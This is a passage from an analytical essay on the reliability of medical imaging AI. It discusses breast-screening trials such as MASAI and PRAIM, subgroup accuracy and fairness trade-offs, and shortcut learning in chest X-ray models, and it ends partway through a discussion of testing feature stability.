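| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
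| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the classifier found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its 20% margin. This established that interval cancers did not become much more common when radiologists did far less reading. The trial counted fewer interval cancers with the classifier (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", with 12% fewer interval cancers.

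Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With the classifier, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If the classifier had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as much as detection rose. Without the classifier, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found later, for example at the next screening round, or never.

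Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, and it harms the patient because she has treatment she didn't need. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* regards the MASAI results as a sign of real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a small cancer may have been caught early or may be one that would have stayed small. The next screening round should help distinguish the two. If the classifier led to earlier diagnoses, that round should find fewer cancers in the women whose mammograms it scored.

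At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial did not test the classifier as a sole reader. Its sensitivity of 80.5% is for radiologists and the classifier working together. Jessie Gommers, its first author, told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial does support programmes in deferring to a low score when deciding to omit the second radiologist. It does not directly support omitting the first as well, because nobody knows how many cancers in the low-scoring group that radiologist caught on her own.

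ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, also bears on that further step. It compared readings of the same women's mammograms by two radiologists and by a classifier. Ciurescu and colleagues report that the classifier alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But radiologists still read all the mammograms, so no woman depended on the classifier for a normal result. The Spanish study led by Elías-Cabot let the classifier read most examinations alone, so long follow-up of the women it cleared would be the most direct evidence available.

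### A larger study without randomisation, and a larger trial to come

PRAIM was over four times the size of MASAI but provides weaker evidence, because its radiologists chose for each examination whether to read with the classifier. The study included 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, and used a classifier made by the company Vara. The classifier tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the classifier rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the classifier and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and slightly fewer recalls. Both results met non-inferiority margins of 10%.

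These rates are estimates from a statistical model. The actual counts were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. An adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists before choosing how to read. Some used the classifier's software for the tagged cases and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The investigators had to change their analysis plan when they learned of this. They then tested the model with an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and it estimated almost none. That makes their correction more credible, but it can't rule out every difference between the readings that radiologists chose to do with the classifier and those they didn't.

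The alerts show more directly what the classifier contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led them to recall 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. Without the alerts, those cancers would have gone undetected at that screening. But the classifier also tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers there were among the rejected alerts, or among the examinations that both the classifier and the radiologists judged normal.

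Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

A much larger randomised trial, EDITH, had begun recruiting in Britain by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). According to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and to randomise by clinic day among three arms. In the first, two people read the mammograms. In the second, a classifier replaces the second reader. In the third, as in MASAI, a classifier decides whether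 one or two people read them. The classifiers will count as successful on detection if they find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and on recall if they lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The researchers set the recall margin in consultation with patient and public representatives.

EDITH improves on the earlier studies in two ways. Each centre will use a classifier drawn at random from several approved products, so the results won't depend on a single vendor. Women whose mammograms a classifier can't process, because of breast implants for example, will have two human readers but still count in their assigned arm. The results will therefore cover the whole service, whereas the main accuracy figures for IDx-DR covered only the people it could assess. But the first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, and at least one person will read every mammogram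 in every arm, so EDITH won't test a classifier as sole reader either.

### What a pooled figure tells a clinician

A meta-analysis by Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies, covering more than 1.2 million mammography examinations, and found that classifiers working alone had an AUC of 0.890, with a confidence interval from 0.858 to 0.915. That interval is for the average across studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of one new study would fall, is wider, from 0.731 to 0.960. A classifier would rank a woman with cancer below a healthy woman 4% of the time at the top of that range and more than a quarter of the time at the bottom.

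The review could not explain this spread. Later studies did not report better accuracy than earlier ones, and studies that added extra cancer cases to their samples did not report better accuracy than those that included consecutive patients. Four European studies averaged an AUC of 0.928 and six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840, but the products, software versions and reading practices also differed, so the gap may be unrelated to geography. A radiologist who knows only that her hospital has bought an AI for mammography can't justifiably assume that its AUC is about 0.89.

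The review also pooled studies of programmes that had introduced a classifier. Cancer detection rose by 22% (confidence interval 8% to 37%) in five studies without randomisation or paired readings, and by 13% in three randomised or paired trials, with an interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. Ciurescu and colleagues advise against relying on the 22% figure, despite its greater precision, because a large sample doesn't separate the classifier's effect from the effect of radiologists' choices about when to use it. They also advise against using the 13% figure, because the classifier was used differently in each of the three trials, and they rely on MASAI's own result instead.

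The review, published in September 2026, describes interval-cancer results as still awaited, but its search stopped at the end of 2025 and MASAI's results appeared in January 2026. Its statement that no trial has yet reported on deaths from breast cancer still fits the evidence from MASAI and PRAIM. None of this evidence carries over to general-purpose AI models. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy, and those trials tested systems built for those tasks.

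## Does average accuracy hold for the patient at hand?

Suppose a radiologist sees an elevated risk score on the mammogram of a woman who has a metal clip in her breast marking the site of an earlier biopsy. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 women whose mammograms had been scored by the AI tool Transpara at one American institution. About 10.6% of the women with elevated scores had cancer. Among those with elevated scores, the rate was 13.6% for women with no clip and no history of breast surgery, and 4.9% for women with a clip. The radiologist's patient belongs to several groups with different cancer rates, so the radiologist has to decide which rate applies to her.

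This is the generality problem for reliabilism. Every belief comes from many kinds of process, each with its own reliability. The radiologist is believing Transpara, but she is also believing Transpara about a woman with a clip, and about a woman under 55 with a clip and dense breasts. Reliabilism gives no verdict on whether her belief is justified until one of these kinds is chosen, and the "appropriate range of cases" in Durán's definition doesn't specify which. Researchers face the same choice whenever they test a classifier on subgroups. For example, reporting accuracy by age but not by scanner means treating only age as relevant.

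The choice is important because a high average can hide very poor accuracy in a small group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, and 50 of them (5%) are in women of one group. The classifier finds 25 of those 50 and 875 of the other 950. Its overall sensitivity is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92.1% = 90%

A woman with cancer in the small group has only a 50% chance of having it detected. If the classifier found all 50 of the group's cancers, its overall sensitivity would rise only to 92.5%, so nobody could spot the problem from the average.

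### Which cases should count?

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that the range of inputs used to measure reliability can't include every possible input. He cites an image-recognition network that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned fire truck for a bobsled. People can still justifiably believe the network when it identifies an upright fire truck. Similarly, failing on upside-down mammograms shouldn't count against a classifier that never receives any.

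The range can also be too narrow. Buijsman draws on *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013), which argues that if every factor that affects accuracy divides the process further, the divisions end in groups that contain only true beliefs or only false ones. Someone who adds numbers when he should multiply them gets 2 × 2 right, and "adding to multiply 2 by 2" is a perfectly reliable process, but his answer is hardly justified. Similarly, a group of women exactly like this patient contains only her, so the classifier's accuracy for that group is either 100% or 0%.

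Buijsman proposes measuring a process's reliability over cases whose input is similar to that of the case at hand, and in which the process gives, or should have given, a similar output. He adds that the reliability must not be accidental. A classifier might meet this condition by having been trained on cases of that kind. He discusses software that infers gender from photographs of faces, which was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group for which it was least accurate. On his view, a user can be justified in believing its output about a white man without being justified in believing its output about someone in that group.

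This proposal rightly compares the woman with the clip to other women with clips. But Buijsman doesn't settle how similar the cases must be, or in what respects. He suggests using a mathematical distance between inputs, limited to plausible changes, and accepts that choosing the size of the range involves a trade-off. A distance between pixels would work poorly for comparing mammograms, because two images can be nearly identical except for the few specks of calcium that point to cancer. In practice, people define the comparison group as narrowly as the data allow, by factors that affect the classifier's accuracy, or by where the classifier is used.

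### As narrow as the data allow

Using the narrowest group with enough data seems sensible, but few groups have enough, because only women with cancer count towards sensitivity. If a classifier has a sensitivity of *p* in a sample of *n* cancers, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a study measures a sensitivity of 85% in a group with 50 cancers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many cancers, about 196. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 24,500 women from the group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, the study needs about 490,000 women in total, more than took part in PRAIM. Comparing two groups is harder still, because with 50 cancers in each, the margin on the difference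 in sensitivity is about 14 points.

Hardly any studies are large enough to measure accuracy in small groups. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) used 306,839 mammograms to study accuracy by region, age, breast density and ethnicity. At 8 cancers per 1,000, that many mammograms would include about 2,450 cancers, but only 49 in a group that made up 2% of the women. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, and MASAI did not record ethnicity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* was inconclusive about sensitivity in two small groups.

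*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference in accuracy by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density, but it had only 202 patients and could easily have missed a large gap. Testing many groups can also suggest gaps that don't exist. If a classifier were equally accurate in 29 groups, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag one or two by chance, on average.

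Ambinder and colleagues describe sensitivity as "preserved" in women with altered breasts. When intermediate and elevated scores both counted as positive, sensitivity was 92.1% in the reference group, 90.5% after surgery and 90.0% with a clip. But the last two figures come from 21 and 20 cancers, and their confidence intervals extend down to about 70%. The evidence about false alarms is much stronger because it comes from thousands of healthy women. The AI gave elevated scores to 2.7% of healthy women in the reference group, 5.9% after surgery and 6.2% with a clip. A radiologist therefore has good evidence that an elevated score is a weaker sign of cancer in a woman with a clip, but only weak evidence that a low score is as reassuring as usual.

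There may also be more than one narrowest group. Suppose one study covers women with clips, another covers women screened on a particular machine, and the patient belongs to both groups. If the studies report different accuracy figures and nobody has tested enough women with both characteristics, the radiologist can't use the rule to choose between the figures.

### Grouping by what affects the classifier

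A radiologist could instead group patients by characteristics that change how well the classifier works, which would include breast density but not the day of the week. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a network that classified regions of mammograms. The densest breasts had a relative risk of false positives of about 2.5. Race and age no longer predicted false positives once the analysis also accounted for image features. This suggests that a radiologist who knows a woman's breast density may learn little more about the risk of a false positive from her race. A screening programme still has reason to look at race, because if dense breasts are more common in one group, that group will have more false positives.

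A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the scanner. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial classifier on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of machine. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images but only 65.7% on Philips images. An executive at the vendor said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

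Part of this gap was due to the threshold. The classifier gave Philips images much lower scores, with a median of 3 compared with 10 for Siemens, so fewer of them reached the threshold whether or not the woman had cancer. Its specificity was 95.4% on Philips images and 76.9% on Siemens images. When Blum and colleagues set a separate threshold for each machine, sensitivity was 77.1% for Philips and 87.8% for Siemens. They chose these thresholds using the test images, so the adjusted figures are probably too high. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, but the confidence intervals for the two machines did not overlap at the single threshold. A radiologist who knew these results would have reason to rely less on a "normal" call for a Philips image.

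Grouping in this way is difficult because nobody knows everything that affects an opaque classifier. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a network for detecting pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, rather than the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis.

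Hidden stratification means that the data contain unlabelled subsets on which a classifier may do much worse. For example, a network for hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Experts can label possible subsets in advance, but only those they think of. They can also look for patterns in the classifier's errors, though they may overlook rare subsets.

A program can sort images into clusters by the network's internal features, so that people can check the clusters with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method barely separated the subsets in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests this may be because training encourages a network to ignore properties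 irrelevant to its task, so its internal features may not distinguish images that differ in them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that failures don't always match the categories that developers have recorded. A good result for every age, sex and ethnic group therefore doesn't rule out a serious weakness in some other group.

A patient characteristic may matter to a classifier's accuracy even if radiologists can't see it in the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't do from images, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. Breast density and age together gave an AUC of only 0.61, so they don't explain most of the mammogram result. The source of the signal may vary between types of image. *Confounders mediate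 AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race from heart ultrasounds did not generalise well to another institution and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics. Neither paper shows that diagnostic classifiers use race, but together they are a good reason to measure a classifier's accuracy separately for each racial group.

### Grouping by where the classifier is used

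A hospital can also measure a classifier's average accuracy across its own patients. This average is useful for choosing a policy, but like a national average, it can hide poor accuracy for a particular group. Local measurement is still necessary because differences in accuracy between groups vary from place to place.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on about 700,000 chest X-rays from three American collections. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a network labelled "no finding". In the Boston collection, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. But in a collection from the National Institutes of Health, men and patients over 80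 had the highest rates. The figure for the over-80s is based on very few images, and the Institutes' hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether correcting such gaps at one hospital also corrects them elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Training methods that gave more weight to the worst-served group, or removed demographic information from the model's internal features, could close the gap with little loss of accuracy.

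The improvement did not reliably carry over to images from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too. But in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was only weakly positive. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes a model trained at Stanford that underdiagnosed men and women almost equally there. On the Boston images, underdiagnosis rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. Models whose internal features held the least demographic information tended to have the smallest gaps at new sites, which may help developers choose between models. A hospital still shouldn't assume a product that treated groups equally in the vendor's tests will do so for its own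 patients.

These studies explain how gaps arise, but they used research networks, so they don't show how large the gaps are in products that clinics use today. Audits from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) found that performance was broadly consistent across age and sex, but it had too few patients from racial and ethnic minorities to draw conclusions about them. The classifier was also active while doctors wrote the reports that served as the reference standard, so its output could have influenced those reports.

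*BenchX* (2026) compared cancer-detection models and found that their performance on a Californian test set differed substantially by age. The models generally did better for Asian patients than for White or Black patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model, trained on images paired with text, and found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 points between women aged 18–40 and women over 80.

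Many developers don't check whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only 11 had compared accuracy between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps of more than five points.

### Equal error rates or equal predictive values?

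If a disease is more common in one group than another, a classifier generally can't perform equally for both in every respect, even with perfect data. When its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, its predictive values, meaning the chances that a positive or negative result is right, will generally differ.

The table shows an invented example with 10,000 younger women, 40 of whom have cancer, and 10,000 older women, 160 of whom do. The first two columns of figures use a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for both groups. The last column raises the operating threshold for the younger women until a positive call is about as likely to be right for them as for the older women.

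| | Older women | Younger women | Younger women, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 144 of 160 | 36 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| False alarms | 492 | 498 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Positive calls that are right | 22.6% | 6.7% | 22.5% |

Bayes' rule explains the conflict. Equal error rates give a positive call the same likelihood ratio in both groups, here 90% / 5% = 18. Because the groups start with different odds of disease, multiplying those odds by 18 gives different final odds. Raising the threshold makes the final odds equal, but only by making the error rates unequal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that when two groups have different rates of disease, only a classifier that makes no mistakes can have the same miss rate, false alarm rate and share of positive calls that are wrong in both groups.

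In their own results, for example, the networks wrongly gave the "no finding" label to a larger share of ill patients among the young than among the old. Yet the label was less often wrong for young patients, because far fewer of them were ill. Yang and colleagues observed a related trade-off, in which models with more similar error rates across age groups tended to differ more in calibration between those groups (a correlation of −0.85 for the "no finding" label).

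To judge one patient's risk, the radiologist needs the predictive value. In the example, 15% of all positive calls are right when both groups share a threshold. If she applies that average to everyone, she will overestimate the risk for flagged younger women and underestimate it for flagged older women.

The miss rate matters more for judging whether a service treats groups fairly. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that services should aim for equal underdiagnosis even when disease rates differ, because ill people in an underdiagnosed group lose treatment they need. Alternatively, a service could recall every woman whose probability of cancer is above the same threshold. This weighs benefit against harm equally for each woman, but it will usually miss a larger share of the cancers in a low-risk group, since fewer of its members reach the threshold. The figures alone don't determine which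 policy is fairer.

Setting a different operating threshold for each group can equalise miss rates, but it may greatly increase false alarms in some groups. It also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Grouping patients by age, sex and race together multiplies the number of thresholds, and some combinations contain too few patients to estimate a threshold reliably.

### When nobody has tested the group

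If a study has found that a classifier does worse in a patient's group, the clinician should allow for this by using the group's figure instead of the average. The lower figure may still be good enough to act on. For example, women with a clip and an elevated Transpara score had a 4.9% chance of cancer, above the illustrative 2% recall threshold used earlier.

If nobody has tested the classifier on the patient's group, the clinician has no figure to replace the average. The mere possibility that the classifier does worse on that group can't defeat her justification for relying on it. Every patient belongs to some untested combination of groups, so if that possibility were enough, no clinician could ever rely on a classifier. She needs a reason to expect a difference, such as something that visibly changes the image. Breast implants give her a much stronger reason than living in a different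 postcode. Without such a reason, the average remains her best estimate, though she should be less confident in it than if someone had tested the classifier on the group.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If 8 in 1,000 women at screening have cancer and the classifier's specificity is 95%, a woman's risk after a "normal" call is about 0.08% if the classifier's sensitivity in her group is 90%, and 0.42% if it is 50%. Both are well below 2%, so the radiologist needn't recall her. The difference is serious for the programme, however, because among 10,000 such women the classifier would miss 40 of the 80 cancers at 50% sensitivity, compared with 8 at 90%.

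For a woman with symptoms, uncertainty about the classifier's sensitivity can change the decision about her care. Suppose her risk before the mammogram is 10% and the classifier has a specificity of 91%. After a "normal" call, her risk is 1.2% if the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, but 5.8% if it is 50%. If further tests are worthwhile when her risk is above 2%, a clinician who can't rule out the lower sensitivity shouldn't skip them because of the "normal" call alone.

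She also has to consider whether human readers do any better. Blum and colleagues measured their performance on images from the same machines. Two radiologists, with a conference to settle suspicious cases, had a sensitivity of 94.3% on Philips images and 83.8% on Siemens images, so they did not seem to share the classifier's difficulty with Philips images. The comparison favours the radiologists, because they had found 115 of the 130 cancers in the study. But they had that advantage on every machine, so it doesn't explain why the classifier did so much worse on Philips images. A radiologist using that classifier has good reason to prefer human readings of those images.

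Often nobody has tested human readers on the patient's group either. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, and add that a network trained on labels from doctors' reports can learn the same bias. A radiologist who rejects a classifier because nobody has tested it on Black women should also ask how accurate her own readings are for them. If nobody knows, the lack of testing counts against both readings, and she needs another reason to prefer her own. A clip in the image gives her one, because she can recognise it and knows that the classifier raises more false alarms in women with clips.

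## Is the classifier responding to the disease or to something that goes with it?

One network was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, so it was probably responding partly to the drain. The drain is an example of a shortcut, an image property that goes with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. A classifier that uses a shortcut can still be right about most patients in a test, so a clinician may have sound accuracy figures and still be badly wrong about how reliable the classifier is for her patient.

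### How training produces a shortcut

Training favours any property that helps separate the labelled groups. Suppose that 80% of the training images with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) show a drain, and 5% of the other images do. A classifier that called every image with a drain positive would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on these images without using the appearance of the lung. The classifier is also likely to learn to detect the drain more easily, because a drain shows up clearly while the edge of a collapsed lung may be a faint line. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives a similar example, in which ECG cables help a model predict atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

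Testing the classifier on images set aside from the same hospitals doesn't expose the problem, because 80% of the sick patients in those images have drains too. The test results would correctly be 80% and 95%. In an emergency department, where patients don't have drains yet, the same rule would miss every collapsed lung.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that relying on a shortcut differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on any new image, including images from its own hospital, so a held-out test reveals the fault. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) explain in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* that further training on similar data doesn't remove a shortcut that still predicts the labels, because training corrects only what causes errors.

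### Pneumonia models that learned the hospital

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. According to labels drawn from radiology reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was also much lower within each source, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure can exceed both because the AUC is based on random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in most pairs the two patients came from different hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images were from the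 NIH, so a rule that ranked images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, would order about 73% of the pairs correctly. In another 25%, both patients came from the same hospital and the rule would tie, which counts as half. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a rule.

They also trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens technicians use to mark left and right helped, but covering them would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used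 machines from different makers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for one hospital can respond to where an image was taken instead of to the disease.

The pneumonia network may not have identified the hospital, even though it is possible to do so. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

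| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, knowing the hospital did not help predict it, and the network did about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored in the internal test and the more its performance dropped in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. How much this hurt its performance in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

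### COVID-19 models that failed elsewhere

Many early COVID-19 classifiers had a worse version of this problem. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this method by combining 408 positive X-rays from an online collection, compiled from scientific papers and websites, with negative X-rays from the NIH.

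The resulting networks did very well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on images from the original collections, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region. Simpler networks had the same weakness. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

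They then took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped their left/right markers, which differed in style between the collections. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds. An experiment like this is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy at a new hospital, where many things change at once.

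Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so some of the accuracy that remained on the Spanish images may have come from positioning. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they could not measure how much of the half of performance that remained came from shortcuts present in both datasets.

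More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could serve as shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, had supplied the positive images in the Spanish dataset, so the fault in that dataset may have come from pairing them with negative images from a different collection.

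### Shortcuts in current models

Larger and newer models also have this problem. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on images paired with text, and all of them did worse on pneumothorax images without drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one such model by training simple classifiers on its internal features. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the older network's 0.94 and 0.77. Both figures are uncertain, because three of the five images they inspected contained an unlabelled drain. Such a gap can also arise even if the model does not rely on drains, since a lung that needs no drain may have collapsed less, making the pneumothorax harder to spot.

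*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) avoided that ambiguity by using a program that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray. It tested four chest X-ray models, including two foundation models, which developers train on very large collections so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Adding one finding changed every model's predictions for all the other findings tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. This is probably because very ill patients often have several findings at once, so any sign of serious illness helps to predict the rest.

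The edits unintentionally added an enlarged heart to 35–50% of the images for most of the other findings, so some of the changed predictions were probably correct, although an enlarged heart is no reason to predict a hernia. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and edited images, most of the effect disappeared, and the model's AUC on outside data rose for five of six findings.

Other studies show only that a shortcut is available to a model. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal features of chest X-ray models to identify which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner, and was correct for 85.7% of images. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been correct for 31.9%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) rightly warns that a model can contain such information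 without using it for diagnosis. It also cites a test of 20 pathology models, several of which grouped tissue images more by medical centre than by biology. When the researchers deliberately correlated the centre with the diagnosis, the models with more accessible technical cues made more errors.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi's study shows how hard it is to tell whether a classifier uses a feature it detects. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one component of an image network focused on text in the top-left corner. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the text, the component gave more weight to the lungs. But disabling the component in a diagnostic model changed only 5% of the diagnoses, and changed them about as often in X-rays where it had not focused on the corner. They infer that other components carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the text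 hardly affected the diagnoses. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would have been a better test.

### Testing whether the features are stable

Nobody can list every shortcut in advance, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that some are invisible to people. A developer or hospital can instead test feature stability by changing things that should not affect the diagnosis and checking whether the output changes.

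| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does a patient get the same output on a repeat scan? | Scan patients twice within a short time and measure how well the scores agree |
| Does the output stay the same across scanners, settings and operators? | Scan the same patients with different machines, settings or operators |
| Does a retrained model give the same output? | Train several copies that differ only in their random seed, and compare them on ordinary and unusual images |
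| Do the highlighted regions stay the same? | Shift or brighten an image slightly and compare the heatmaps |

The usual measure for repeat scans is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between repeat scans)

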